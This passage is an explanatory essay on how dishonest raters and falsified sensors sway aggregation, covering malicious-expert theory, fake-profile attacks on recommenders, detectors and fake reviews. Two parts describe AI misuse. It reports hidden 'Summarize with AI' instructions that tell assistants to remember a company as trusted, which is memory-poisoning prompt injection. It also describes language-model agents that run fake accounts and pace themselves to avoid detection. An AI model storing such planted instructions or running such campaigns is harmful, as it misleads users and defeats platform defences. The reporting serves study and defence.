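# Dishonest sources in recommender systems and sensor fusion, and the malicious-expert models they motivate

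## How systems combine many sources, and what makes a source dishonest

A recommender system suggests films, products, news stories or files to a person based on other people's ratings. Sensor fusion combines the readings of several instruments into one estimate that is less uncertain than any of them would give alone. A car, for instance, may work out its position from a satellite receiver and motion sensors. Shops and film sites depend on recommenders, and navigation and automated driving depend on sensor fusion. Both technologies combine many reports into a single number, and anyone who can falsify some of the reports can push that number in the direction they choose.

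A source is anything that supplies information for such a system to combine, for example a rater, a sensor, an account or another model. The aggregator is the rule or system that combines the information. Mathematicians who study the problem in the abstract call the sources "experts" and the aggregator a "forecaster". An expert in this sense needs no skill, so a film critic, a thermometer and a tossed coin can all be experts.

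### The weighted average

Most of these systems have a weighted average at their core. Each source i sends a report xᵢ, and the aggregator holds a weight wᵢ for it, which is that source's share of influence. The weights add up to 1, and the combined prediction is

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose three people rate a film 8, 7 and 8 out of 10, and their weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The prediction is 4 + 2.1 + 1.6 = 7.7. If the third person dislikes the director and reports 3 instead of 8, the prediction drops to 6.7. This one-point drop is the liar's weight (0.2) times the size of the lie (5). A dishonest source can therefore do more damage by telling a bigger lie or by gaining more weight. A ten-point scale caps the size of the lie, so a dishonest rater can increase the damage mainly by gaining weight. A position sensor's false readings may have no such cap.

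### Three ways to set the weights

Recommenders often weight people by similarity of taste. In Credence, a system for rating files on peer-to-peer networks, each user gave a high rating to other users whose votes on the same files resembled their own (Tran, Min et al., *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting*, 2009). In a simplified version, if Alice has agreed with Bob on nine files out of ten and with Carol on three out of ten, she gives them weights in proportion to 9 and 3, or 0.75 for Bob and 0.25 for Carol. Each user has a different set of weights, since Carol may be an excellent guide for someone else. But agreement is easy to produce, and Tran and colleagues note that an attacker can build up standing in such systems by voting correctly on things he does not care about.

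Sensor fusion instead weights instruments by variance, which measures how widely an instrument's readings scatter around their average. Inverse-variance weighting gives each instrument a weight in proportion to 1 divided by its variance. Two thermometers with variances of 1 and 4 have inverse variances of 1 and 0.25, which sum to 1.25, so the weights are 1/1.25 = 0.8 and 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. If the instruments are unbiased and their errors independent, these weights give the smallest possible variance for a weighted average, 0.8, which is lower than either thermometer's own variance. The Kalman filter, the standard method for fusing readings over time, applies the same principle. But the formula takes the variances as given. If somebody keeps the more precise thermometer five degrees warmer than its surroundings, its readings scatter no more than before, so its weight stays at 0.8 and the fused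 temperature rises by four degrees.

The remaining method weights sources by track record, and the theory of malicious experts starts from it. Truong (2018), in *Learning from Expert Advice Framework*, traces the idea to work on repeated games by Blackwell and Hannan, and its modern form to Littlestone and Warmuth and to Vovk. In each round, every expert makes a prediction, the forecaster combines the predictions, and then the true outcome is revealed. The multiplicative weights rule then multiplies the weight of every expert that was wrong by a penalty factor ε between 0 and 1, leaves the other weights unchanged, and divides all the weights by their new total so that they again add up to 1.

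Suppose two experts each have weight 1/2, and ε = 0.5. The first predicts 1 and the second predicts 0, so the forecast is 0.5. The outcome is 1, so the forecaster's loss, meaning the distance between forecast and outcome, is 0.5. The second expert was wrong, so its weight falls to 0.25, while the first keeps 0.5. Dividing each weight by the total, 0.75, gives the first expert 2/3 and the second 1/3. If the second expert alone keeps being wrong, its rescaled weight falls to 1/5, 1/9 and then 1/17, and it soon has little effect on the forecast.

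Two features of the rule matter when one expert is dishonest. First, when both experts are wrong in the same round, both weights shrink by the same factor and rescaling restores them, so a dishonest expert loses no weight by lying in a round where the honest expert is mistaken. Second, an expert can regain lost weight. If the second expert, now at 1/3, is right in a round where the first is wrong, the weights return to exactly 1/2 each.

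Recommenders can use track records too, but the "true outcome" is then a matter of taste. *Convergence Analysis for an Online Recommendation System* (Truong, Kiyavash and Borkar, 2011) describes a recommender that treats its users as experts and keeps a separate set of weights for each person it advises. After Alice watches a film, her verdict, good or bad, serves as the outcome. An expert's accuracy, usually written μ, is the probability that it is right in a given round, which in this system means that it agrees with Alice. An honest rater who does not share her taste therefore counts as an inaccurate expert.

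The usual measure of success for such a forecaster is regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best single expert over the same rounds. *Robust Online Learning* (2026) restates the classical theorem that, with N experts and T rounds, a suitable randomised forecaster can keep its expected regret to the order of √(T log N), so its regret per round shrinks towards zero as T grows. The theorem holds for any set of experts, including ones that adapt to what has happened so far. But because regret is relative to the best expert, a forecaster whose experts are all bad can have zero regret and still be wrong most of the time.

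### Faulty, self-interested and malicious sources

Sources give false reports for different reasons, and the reason determines what the falsehoods look like.

A faulty source makes unintended errors. A thermometer that has drifted by two degrees is off by the same amount regardless of what depends on its reading, and a careless rater misrates good and bad films alike. Theorists usually model such errors as noise. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) studies a learner that observes an expert's results. It represents an imperfect expert as one that picks the best action most of the time and some other action with a small probability. It treats an adversarial expert, whose policy can be anything, as a separate concern.

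A self-interested source misreports to gain something for itself. The gain may be outside the system, as when a seller praises its own product, or it may be more weight within the system. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, studied experts who care about the weight an algorithm gives them because it brings reputation and influence. They found that the way the algorithm measures loss determines whether honest reporting is an expert's best strategy. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain. Under absolute loss (the distance between report and outcome), an honest report of 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while an exaggerated report of 1 has an expected loss of only 0.4. Under squared loss the honest report does better, with an expected loss of 0.24 against 0.4. An expert under absolute loss therefore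 does best to report 1 for any belief above 0.5 and 0 for any belief below it. If two equally weighted experts have beliefs of 0.9 and 0.45, honest reports produce a forecast of 0.675, but exaggerated reports of 1 and 0 produce an uninformative 0.5.

*No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) shows with worked examples that experts can sometimes gain influence over standard multiplicative-weights algorithms by misreporting. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) gives a real example of a system that may create this incentive: FiveThirtyEight, a website that combined pollsters' numbers according to their past performance. The paper argues that pollsters may report more extreme beliefs than they hold to climb the ranking. This is plausible, but the paper names no pollster that did so.

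A malicious source aims to make the combined prediction wrong. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) gives the standard model, which has one honest expert and one malicious expert. The honest expert is right with probability μ in every round. The malicious expert knows μ and the true outcome before it reports, and decides each round whether to lie. Its only gain is the forecaster's loss. Its own weight, usually written ρ, matters to it only because a lie does more harm when that weight is higher, so it will tell the truth for a while if that makes later lies more effective.

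Self-interest is easy to confuse with malice because both produce false reports that can ruin a prediction. A studio that buys praise for a bad film causes an error only on that film and only in its favor, and it would be content if the film turned out to be good. A malicious expert wants the prediction to be wrong, whether that means underrating a good film or overrating a bad one. Sensors have no intentions, so a "lying" or "malicious" sensor is one whose readings someone has falsified.

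### One corrupted source or many fake accounts

Attackers also differ in how many sources they control. The standard model has a single malicious expert. On a website where anyone can register, one person can open thousands of accounts. Computer scientists call these accounts Sybils, after the name J. R. Douceur gave the attack in a 2002 paper.

If an aggregator gives all accounts equal starting weight, an attacker can gain influence by creating fake ones. With m fake accounts among n honest ones, the attacker starts with m/(n + m) of the total weight, so fifty fakes against a hundred honest raters hold a third. The relevant n is the number of honest people who rate a particular item, which is far smaller than the site's membership. In *DSybil*, a 2009 paper on defending recommenders, Yu, Shi and colleagues estimate that typically only about 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of honest users vote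 on an object. They calculate that if an attacker controls a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) of 100,000 machines, and a defence limits the attacker to one account per machine, a site would still need 10 to 100 million honest users for its genuine voters to match the fakes on a single item. They count bribed users and stolen accounts along with invented ones, because all of them vote as the attacker wishes.

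Fake identities are usually less of a problem in sensor fusion, because someone who has wired twelve thermometers into a building will notice a thirteenth. An attacker generally has to corrupt a sensor that the system already trusts. The effect then depends on how much weight the system gives that sensor and how far its readings are falsified.

### Where the malicious expert came from

Research on expert advice traditionally assumed honest experts and looked for a rule that would combine their advice well. The malicious-expert papers instead fix the rule, usually multiplicative weights, and study how much damage one dishonest expert can do to it. Truong and Kiyavash first posed this question in *Optimal adversarial strategies in learning with expert advice* (2013). Their abstract describes an expert who intends to compromise "the recommendation system by providing wrong recommendations",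 and mentions no sensors. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2018 overview by Truong, Kiyavash and Etesami, also considers only recommendation systems.

Truong's dissertation of the same year contains the fullest account of the motivation and discusses sensor fusion alongside recommenders. On recommenders, Truong writes that malicious identities may cast misleading votes or take over real users' accounts, and that the damage grows the longer they go unnoticed. The evidence is two reviews of *Interstellar* on IMDB, where users score films from 1 to 10. One reviewer gave it 1 while admitting that the film was not that bad. The other's honest score was 6, but "I rated it 1 to balance the 'emotional' ratings". Both reviewers misreported their opinions to move the overall score. Truong concedes that such behaviour can occur without malicious intent, and malice is hard to see here, because both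 people thought the public score was too high and wanted to bring it closer to what they believed the film deserved. The harm is also small, since a 1 in place of a 6 among a thousand equally weighted ratings lowers the average by 0.005.

Truong discusses sensors in less detail and cites no incident. In the setting he describes, a central decision maker receives readings from sensors, one or more of which may be malicious, and the damage could be significant where readings are costly to obtain. The same introduction includes three more hypothetical scenarios: a campaign that gets raters trusted on a few films and then has them mispredict the one that matters, falsified GPS signals that send drivers down the same road, and intruders who tamper with a smart building's temperature sensors. The film scenario is close to the strategy analysed later in the theory.

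Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System With a Malicious Expert*, briefly describe the two examples that later readers are most likely to meet. They write that users of IMDB or Netflix do not always report their true ratings, for reasons such as steering the outcome towards their own preferences. They also write that a malicious sensor in a sensor network can inject false signals and mislead the central decision maker.

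The citations behind these sentences do not fill the gap. In the preprint of the same paper, Etesami and colleagues (2020) support the film example with *DSybil*, by Yu and colleagues, and a theoretical paper on public opinion. They support the sensor example with an earlier theoretical paper on malicious experts that Etesami and Kiyavash co-wrote. Yu and colleagues list Netflix among the systems that misleading votes could harm, but they designed their defence for sites where an item is simply good or bad, and say that it cannot yet capture Netflix or Amazon, which use five-star scales. A paper by Tran and colleagues, which the preprint cites only in a list of related problems, provides better evidence. Tran and colleagues examined voting records from the news site Digg, found hundreds of suspicious articles among those the site had marked as popular, and judged from a manual sample that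 at least half of these showed strong signs of fake-account voting. This is a documented attack, but it involved many accounts promoting particular stories rather than a single expert trying to cause errors.

The mathematics of the malicious-expert model holds whether or not anyone has ever attacked a real system. In the model, a single source knows the truth before it reports and tries to make the prediction as wrong as possible. The aggregator sees the outcome after every round and adjusts the sources' weights. A real attack on a rating site or a navigation system may have all of these features or hardly any.

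## How fake accounts change what a recommender suggests

Collaborative filtering, the most common method behind recommenders, predicts what one person will like from the behaviour of other people. Its oldest form compares users directly. To predict how Alice will rate a film, the system looks for people whose past ratings resemble hers (her neighbours) and averages their opinions of the film, with more weight for the more similar people. Some people rate generously and others harshly, so the system averages deviations: how far above or below their own mean the neighbours rated the film. The formula is

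r̂ₐᵢ = r̄ₐ + Σ sₐᵥ(rᵥᵢ − r̄ᵥ) / Σ |sₐᵥ|

Here r̄ₐ is Alice's mean rating, sₐᵥ is her similarity to neighbour v, rᵥᵢ is that neighbour's rating of item i, and r̄ᵥ is the neighbour's mean rating. The sums run over the neighbours who have rated item i.

Suppose Alice's mean rating is 3 out of 5. Two honest neighbours, each with similarity 0.8, rated a film 1 point below their own means. The weighted average of their deviations is (−0.8 − 0.8)/1.6 = −1, so the system predicts that Alice would rate the film 2. An attacker then adds three fake profiles with similarity 0.9, each of which rates the film 2 points above its own mean. The weighted average becomes (−1.6 + 5.4)/(1.6 + 2.7) ≈ 0.88, which raises the prediction to 3.88, high enough for the film to be worth suggesting. Many systems use only a fixed number of nearest neighbours. If this one used three, the fake profiles would displace both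 honest neighbours and the prediction would be 5.

A fake profile becomes similar to real users by rating other items plausibly, and that similarity gives weight to its false rating of the target. The false rating does not lower the profile's similarity to Alice at first, because the system computes similarity from items that both have rated, and Alice has not yet rated the target. It counts against the profile only after she follows the recommendation and rates the film herself, and even then it is one disagreement among many ratings. If the system measured similarity as the share of films on which two people agree, a profile that had matched Alice on 49 films out of 50 would fall from 0.98 to 0.96. For the same false rating, the multiplicative weights rule with ε = 0.5 would halve the source's weight before rescaling.

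### What attackers want, and the early profiles

Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, describe the possible aims of such an attack. An attacker can "push" an item so that more people see it, "nuke" an item so that fewer do, or damage the whole recommender so that people stop trusting it and perhaps turn to a competitor. A seller who pushes his own headphones is a self-interested source, whereas damaging the whole system comes closest to what a malicious expert wants. Such damage is also harder to cause with the formula above, because the attacker has to lie about many items, including some that Alice has rated, and each lie about those items makes the fake profile less similar to hers.

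The early fake profiles differed mainly in how they rated items other than the target. A random profile draws those ratings from the overall distribution of ratings on the site, which had a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 1.1 in the film ratings Lam and Riedl used. An average profile rates each item near that item's own mean, which requires the attacker to know more but shifts predictions further. A bandwagon profile rates both the target and very popular items highly, so it resembles the many real users who like those items.

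Lam and Riedl added between 25 and 100 fake users to a large set of film ratings. Each fake user rated every film, because practical systems give less weight to similarities based on only a few shared ratings. Lam and Riedl did not try to hide these accounts, and an account that has rated every film is easy to spot. Later attacks usually give each fake profile about as many ratings as an average user makes.

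### Recommenders that do not compare users directly

Matrix factorisation describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, it multiplies the user's list by the item's list entry by entry and adds up the products. It fits the numbers to the known ratings, with a penalty λ for large values.

A version with one number each shows how a fake account moves it. Let p be a user's number, q the item's number and r the user's rating as a deviation from the mean, so that the system predicts r as p × q. If the users' numbers stay fixed, the best value for the item is

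q = Σ pr / (Σ p² + λ)

If λ = 1 and two honest users with p = 1 rated the film 1 below their means, then q = −2/3, or about −0.67. Three fake users with p = 1 who rate it 2 above their means change q to (−2 + 6)/(5 + 1) = +0.67, and every real user with a positive p now gets a favourable prediction. The fake users' ordinary-looking ratings of other films give them a p like that of real people. If 200 honest people had rated the film, the same three accounts would move q only from −1.00 to −0.95. The number of honest people who have rated the target therefore matters a great deal for the experiments below.

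Graph-based recommenders represent users and items as points and connect each user to the items they have watched, bought or rated. Each point has a set of numbers, which the recommender repeatedly mixes with those of the points connected to it. A fake account connected to both a well-liked film and an obscure one creates a short path between them, so some of the numbers of the well-liked film's audience get mixed into the obscure film's. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2018) was an early study of attacks on these recommenders.

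### Simulated attacks in 2025 and 2026

In nearly all the experiments, researchers take a public dataset, treat everyone in it as genuine, add fake users, retrain the recommender, and measure the share of genuine users who now find the target item in their list of suggestions. This share is called the hit rate. For a hit rate at 20, each list has twenty items.

Recent work tries to use fewer fake users or make them more lifelike. Earlier attacks typically needed fake accounts equal to at least 1 per cent of users, or 10,000 accounts on a site with a million users. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sought to reduce that number and tested shares of 0.1 and 0.05 per cent. Its attack links the target to a second item that is easier to recommend, so that the target rises in the recommendations along with it.

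In *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (2025), Qiao, Chen and colleagues generated whole user histories with a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step, as many image generators do. They added a term that keeps the fake users from clustering together. In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), Yang, Li and colleagues had a language model write a review to go with each fake rating, in voices such as a price-conscious shopper's. In *Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (2025), Wang and Du gave fake users attributes such as age and occupation, sampled from real people's records, because some recommenders also use these.

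*An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, September 2026) describes the attack that behaves most like the malicious expert of the theory. Language-model agents run the fake accounts, and a coordinating agent monitors the suggestions those accounts receive. Some accounts behave normally to build a credible history while others promote the target item, and the group slows down or pauses when its actions seem to be losing effect. The malicious expert times its lies in a similar way, but the agents are only meant to get a particular item recommended.

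The table gives one or two results from each of the four main studies. These results are not directly comparable because the studies used different datasets, list lengths and numbers of fake users.

| Study | Dataset | Recommender | Fake users | List length | Hit rate without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mao and colleagues | Amazon Books, 21,965 users | Matrix factorisation | 0.1% (10 accounts) | 20 | 0% → 1.14% |
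| Mao and colleagues | MovieLens 1M, 6,040 users | Matrix factorisation | 0.1% (3 accounts) | 20 | 5.36% → 6.51% |
| Qiao and colleagues | MovieLens 1M, 6,038 users | Graph-based | 1% (60 accounts) | 50 | 0.04% → 0.83% |
| Yang and colleagues | Amazon Musical Instruments, 1,429 users | Reads review text | 0.5% (7 accounts) | 10 | 0% → 33.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | Amazon Musical Instruments, 1,429 users | Reads review text | 3% (43 accounts) | 10 | 0% → 56.2% |
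| Nguyen and colleagues | MovieLens 100K, about 940 users | Matrix factorisation | 0.5–3%, depending on the test | 10 | 0.18% → 4.0% |

The difficulty of these attacks depends on the number of fake accounts relative to the number of real people who have rated the target, as Yu and colleagues argued for voting sites, so the share of fake users is a poor guide to it. The Books dataset has 172,066 interactions for 20,679 books, or about eight per book. Ten fake accounts are a tiny fraction of the users, yet they more than double the audience of an average book. In MovieLens 1M the average film has about 233 interactions, so three fake accounts add little more than 1 per cent. This probably explains much of why the attack did so much better on books, relative to its starting point, than on films. In the musical instruments data the average product has about eleven reviews, so 43 fake reviewers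 outnumber the genuine ones by almost four to one. On that data, even random profiles, the 2004 design, got the target shown to 26 per cent of users of a matrix-factorisation recommender.

Some of the effects are also small in absolute terms. In their main test on Books, Mao and colleagues targeted a group of users with similar tastes. Every hit rate in that test is a multiple of 0.095 per cent, which is one person in about 1,050. If the group was that size, the hit rate of 1.14 per cent represents twelve people. On MovieLens 1M, one of their recommenders had hit rates of 6.41 and 7.04 per cent in two runs without an attack. The attack's gains on that recommender were 0.32 and 0.21 percentage points, well within this variation. The result on Books is more convincing because the hit rate was zero without an attack, and an older attack with the same budget did not raise it.

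The agentic attack's lead also depends on the comparison. In the main MovieLens 100K test, its hit rate was 4.0 per cent, almost three times the best earlier result of 1.36 per cent. In a separate test where all the language-model attacks used Claude Opus 4.5, the agentic attack reached 4.15 per cent and the better of its two rivals reached 3.52 per cent. With Gemma 2 2B, a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, the agentic attack still reached 2.24 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues report that an attack takes about 24 minutes, while some older methods need hours of training. The reduction in the time, computing power and expertise needed may matter more than the gain in hit rate.

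The contribution of the written reviews is less clear. Three of the five recommenders that Yang and colleagues attacked read only ratings, so review text could affect them only by influencing which fake ratings the attack chose. With 3 per cent fake users on the musical instruments data, the hit rate was 63 per cent for matrix factorisation and 26 per cent for LightGCN, a widely used graph-based recommender. The choice of recommender made more difference than how well the reviews were written. The 33 per cent hit rate from seven accounts suggests that recommenders that do read reviews are more vulnerable to fake ones.

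### How well detectors find fake profiles

Lam and Riedl suspected that the usual accuracy measures would not reveal an attack on a recommender, and later results support them. In *SemanticShield*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often a recommender under attack still suggested items that people went on to choose. Averaged over six attacks with 1 per cent fake users, this rate fell from 34.65 to 34.34 per cent on MovieLens 1M. The largest relative fall on their three datasets was about 4 per cent, on clothing. An operator who watched only overall accuracy would probably miss such a small fall. These attacks raise one item in many people's recommendations and leave most predictions unchanged, so they cause very little of the general error that a malicious expert seeks.

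Dedicated detectors examine the accounts themselves. Older ones search for profiles unusually similar to each other or far from the norm, and their performance varies widely. One of these, GAGE, is designed to find coordinated groups. In a test by Li and colleagues on MovieLens 1M, it caught every bandwagon profile but no random profiles, and it wrongly flagged more than a fifth of genuine users.

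SemanticShield first picks out accounts that closely resemble another account or rate many obscure items. It then uses a small language model to judge, from the titles and descriptions of everything each suspect has rated, whether a real person would have chosen those items. On MovieLens 1M it caught 100 per cent of fake users and wrongly flagged 0.07 per cent of genuine ones. The corresponding figures were 99.4 and 0.24 per cent on a news dataset, and 99.7 and 0.51 per cent on Amazon clothing. Li and colleagues had trained it on examples of the six attacks used in these tests, but it also caught at least 96.7 per cent of fake users from two attacks absent from its training.

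Even such low false-alarm rates become a problem when fake accounts are rare. The clothing dataset has 10,560 users, so 1 per cent is about 106 fakes. The detector would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 54 real people, a third of all the accounts it flagged. At the 0.05 per cent share that IndirectAD uses, a site with a million users would have 500 fakes. A false-alarm rate of 0.51 per cent would flag about 5,100 real people, so more than nine in ten flagged accounts would be genuine. A site could still use the detector to choose accounts for closer inspection, but could hardly ban people on its results alone.

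SemanticShield has not been tested against the newest attacks, and the detectors that have been did badly. Nguyen and colleagues ran five detectors on five datasets. The detectors caught 57 to 92 per cent of the fake users from three earlier attacks, but only 26 to 35 per cent of those from the agentic group. Another detector, Catch the Black Sheep, starts from a few suspicious actions and spreads suspicion to connected accounts. It caught 95 per cent of fakes on MovieLens 1M in tests by Li and colleagues, but when Mao and colleagues later tried it against IndirectAD, its best AUC was 0.22. AUC is the probability that a detector ranks a random fake account as more suspicious than a random genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5.

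Scores this far below guessing are useful because the detector's output can be reversed. Reversing the ranking of a detector with an AUC of 0.22 gives an AUC of 0.78. The five detectors in the agentic study were right about 33 to 40 per cent of accounts, so reversing every verdict would make them right about 60 to 67 per cent. The new fake users look more normal than real people, whose tastes are odd and scattered. Qiao and colleagues also found that their fake users on MovieLens 100K lay closer to the centre of the population than genuine users did (an average distance of 1.13 against 1.63), and that their distances varied less than a tenth as much. A detector that looked for groups of suspiciously typical accounts might do better, though attackers could adapt to that too, and it would not help against cruder attacks.

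Making an attack harder to detect can also make it less effective. Mao and colleagues built a simple detector that looks for unusual pairings of items. It scored an AUC of 0.72 against the full version of their attack, which had a hit rate of 0.74 per cent. When only 30 per cent of the fake profiles contained the unusual pairing, the AUC fell to 0.61 and the hit rate to 0.40 per cent. Yang and colleagues did not test their fake reviews against an existing detector because, they said, current detectors mainly examine ratings. They showed instead that the text reads fluently and that the profiles overlap with real ones on a plot, which is weaker evidence that a platform would miss them.

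### From old datasets to working services

These simulations show that the algorithms behind common recommenders let a few fake accounts change how an obscure item is ranked, but they are much weaker evidence of what the same accounts would achieve on a large site today. The two MovieLens datasets contain ratings by at most a few thousand people, collected in the late 1990s and around 2000. A commercial service has far more users, and a targeted item may have a much larger audience than the average book in the filtered Amazon data, which has eight readers.

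The simulated attacker also does not face the defences of real platforms, which check new accounts, limit registrations, look for automated behaviour and examine the timing of actions. Partly for these reasons, Mao and colleagues say their results are not direct evidence about industrial systems. Their attacker also had access to part of the site's own data or to data from a closely related site. Qiao and colleagues gave their attacker a random quarter of all interactions.

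Simulations also leave out the people who receive the suggestions. They count a hit whenever an item appears in a list, whether or not anyone would have clicked on it. On a live site, disappointed viewers would give the promoted film bad ratings, which would work against the attack. However, ratings can also move in the attack's favour. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment by Cosley and colleagues in which people shifted their own ratings towards manipulated predictions. When this happens, a false prediction changes the "true outcome" that the system later uses to judge its sources. The malicious-expert model does not include this possibility.

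The simulations are still arguably worth taking seriously. Qiao and colleagues point out that industrial recommenders continue to rely heavily on collaborative filtering, especially in the early stage that cuts a huge catalogue down to a shortlist. An attack that works on this stage could get an item onto the shortlist, but tests on a single model can't show whether the item would survive the later stages.

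### Experiments on live services

A few researchers have tested attacks on real services, though the best-known experiments are now old. Xing and colleagues (2013) attacked the personalised suggestions of YouTube, Amazon and Google Search by polluting individual users' histories rather than adding fake raters. They used a web page that made a visitor's browser send requests to the service without the visitor's knowledge. The service treated this false activity as a sign of the person's interests. The method is hard to use on a large scale because it has to go through each victim's browser.

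Yang, Gong and Cai, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), attacked the lists that appear beside a video or product, such as "people who viewed this also viewed". These lists depend on co-visits, meaning that the same person looked at both items. In the version that Google had described for YouTube, the similarity of two videos is

sᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / (wᵢ × wⱼ)

where wᵢⱼ is the number of co-visits and wᵢ and wⱼ are the total views of each video. Dividing by total views stops very popular videos from appearing everywhere, but it favours obscure ones. If two videos each have 100 co-visits with the same hit, and one has 1,000 views in total while the other has 100,000, the less popular video scores a hundred times higher. YouTube excluded videos with very few views to limit this effect.

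Using scripts on a single computer, the three researchers promoted 20 videos on YouTube within three weeks. On average, each appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 other videos, which had over 600,000 views between them. That total does not measure how many people saw the promoted video in a list or watched it. The researchers report that the recommenders of eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn were also vulnerable. In simulations, replacing exact view counts with rough ranges weakened the attack considerably, because the attacker could no longer plan as precisely.

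The YouTube test avoids the main weakness of the simulations because it was run against whatever defences the site had at the time. It also shows that an attacker may not need fake accounts, because visits from people who had not logged in also counted. But its results reflect services as they were almost a decade ago, and the attackers were researchers with no commercial motive.

Research on fake profiles relies on a few old examples of real attackers, and does not always use them carefully. Yang, Li and colleagues list Amazon, Sony and eBay among the companies that have reported suffering such attacks. In the Sony case that Lam and Riedl describe, the company itself was responsible for the deception. Sony Pictures admitted in 2001 that it had promoted its films with quotes from critics who did not exist. On eBay, some users were buying good ratings from other members to improve their own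 reputations.

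## Paid and coordinated raters on real platforms

In 2004, Lam and Riedl described a trade in good ratings on eBay, which has since grown into a business with its own brokers. Sellers pay for product reviews, fraudsters inflate the play counts of songs, and political campaigners organise votes on fact-checks. How much outsiders can learn about each activity depends on who holds the records. Amazon publishes little more than yearly totals, but X, formerly Twitter, publishes all the ratings in its fact-checking programme and the code that processes them. Researchers can therefore test how few votes can change a result.

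### Fake reviews on Amazon

The most detailed evidence on the review trade, now several years old, comes from *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022), a study of large private groups on Facebook and other sites where sellers recruit reviewers. According to *Study Examines the Impact of Fake Online Reviews on Sales*, a summary from the study's publisher, INFORMS, sellers promote a product in such a group and then pay members to buy it. Unlike the fake profiles in simulations, which have to imitate genuine customers, these reviewers are real people who bought the product, and only their opinion is not genuine.

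The three economists recorded by hand which products sellers were promoting in the groups and followed those products on Amazon. Some already had many reviews and high ratings. After a seller bought reviews, a product's average rating and number of reviews rose significantly, but only for a short time. Sellers who buy reviews may also cut the price or advertise more in the same week, so a before-and-after comparison could not show whether the higher rating itself raised sales. The economists therefore used a sharp, temporary change in Amazon's policy, whose timing the sellers did not control. They concluded that manipulated ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

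Amazon deleted roughly half of the reviews on these products, but took more than 100 days on average, and the sellers kept what they earned in the meantime. Almost none of the sellers were well-known brands. Once they stopped buying reviews, their products' ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that the fake reviews had mostly promoted poor products. Disappointed customers corrected the false ratings, but only after they had spent their money. The simulated attacks on recommenders leave out this correction.

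The economists started from the recruitment groups, so they knew which products had bought reviews whether or not Amazon had noticed. Their figure for deletions is therefore some evidence of what Amazon missed. It applies only to sellers who recruited in groups the economists could find, and to Amazon's defences at the time.

Amazon (2024) reported that it had blocked more than 250 million suspected fake reviews in 2023, and it later reported more than 275 million for 2024. For 2025, Amazon's *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* gives only "hundreds of millions", so it is unclear whether the number rose or fell. These figures count only the reviews that Amazon caught. Amazon's models use a reviewer's links to other accounts, sign-in activity and review history, among many other signals.

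These totals don't show how many fake reviews get through, because that also depends on the share Amazon catches. If Amazon blocks B fake reviews and catches a share d of all those submitted, then B(1 − d)/d get through. With B at 275 million, that is about 2.8 million if Amazon catches 99 per cent, 31 million if it catches 90 per cent, and 275 million if it catches half. The increase from 2023 to 2024 could mean that sellers bought more reviews, or that Amazon became better at spotting them or stricter about what it calls suspicious.

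Amazon also sues brokers. In 2024, it and Google each sued Bigboostup.com, which Amazon accused of selling fake reviews. PYMNTS's *Amazon Recasts Marketplace Fraud as a Broader Trust Problem* reports that legal action in 2025 helped to close more than 100 websites connected with fake reviews and scams. A US Federal Trade Commission rule against buying and selling fake reviews took effect in October 2024, and a British ban followed in April 2025. Lawsuits and closures show that the trade exists, but they are a poor measure of its size because a broker can reopen under another name.

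### Fake plays and planted instructions

Streaming services count plays instead of reviews, and generally pay rights holders according to their share of listening. Someone who uploads a song and has software play it thousands of times collects royalties that would otherwise go to other musicians. Plays can also count as votes for a song, since recommenders infer people's tastes from what they listen to.

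Generated music has made this fraud easier, because a fraudster no longer needs musicians to fill a catalogue. The French streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1 to 3 per cent of streams, and in 2025 up to 85 per cent of their streams were fraudulent. Multiplying the two figures suggests that fraudulent plays of generated tracks made up at most about 2.5 per cent of all streams. This estimate excludes plays bought for human-made music and any fraud Deezer failed to detect. Deezer keeps generated tracks out of its recommendations, so the fake plays may earn royalties there without changing what other listeners hear.

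Some companies try to influence the recommendations of AI assistants more directly. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that businesses were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. Clicking the button opens the reader's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary of the page, along with an instruction to remember the company as a source to trust or recommend. Many assistants store facts about their users between conversations. An assistant that stores this instruction may treat it as the user's own preference and favour the company in later answers.

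A fake profile must agree with real people on other items before it gains influence. The hidden instruction skips that stage by directing the aggregator to give a source more weight. The method is also cheap, because free software generates the buttons. It can benefit people other than the company, since an assistant that treats a website as trustworthy may treat comments strangers have posted there the same way.

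Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, including businesses in health and finance. All were real businesses promoting themselves, so these sources were self-interested rather than malicious. The figures include attempts whether or not they worked. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some previously reported cases in its own assistant, Copilot. The search covered only links in emails, so 50 is not an estimate of the total.

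### How Community Notes scores a note

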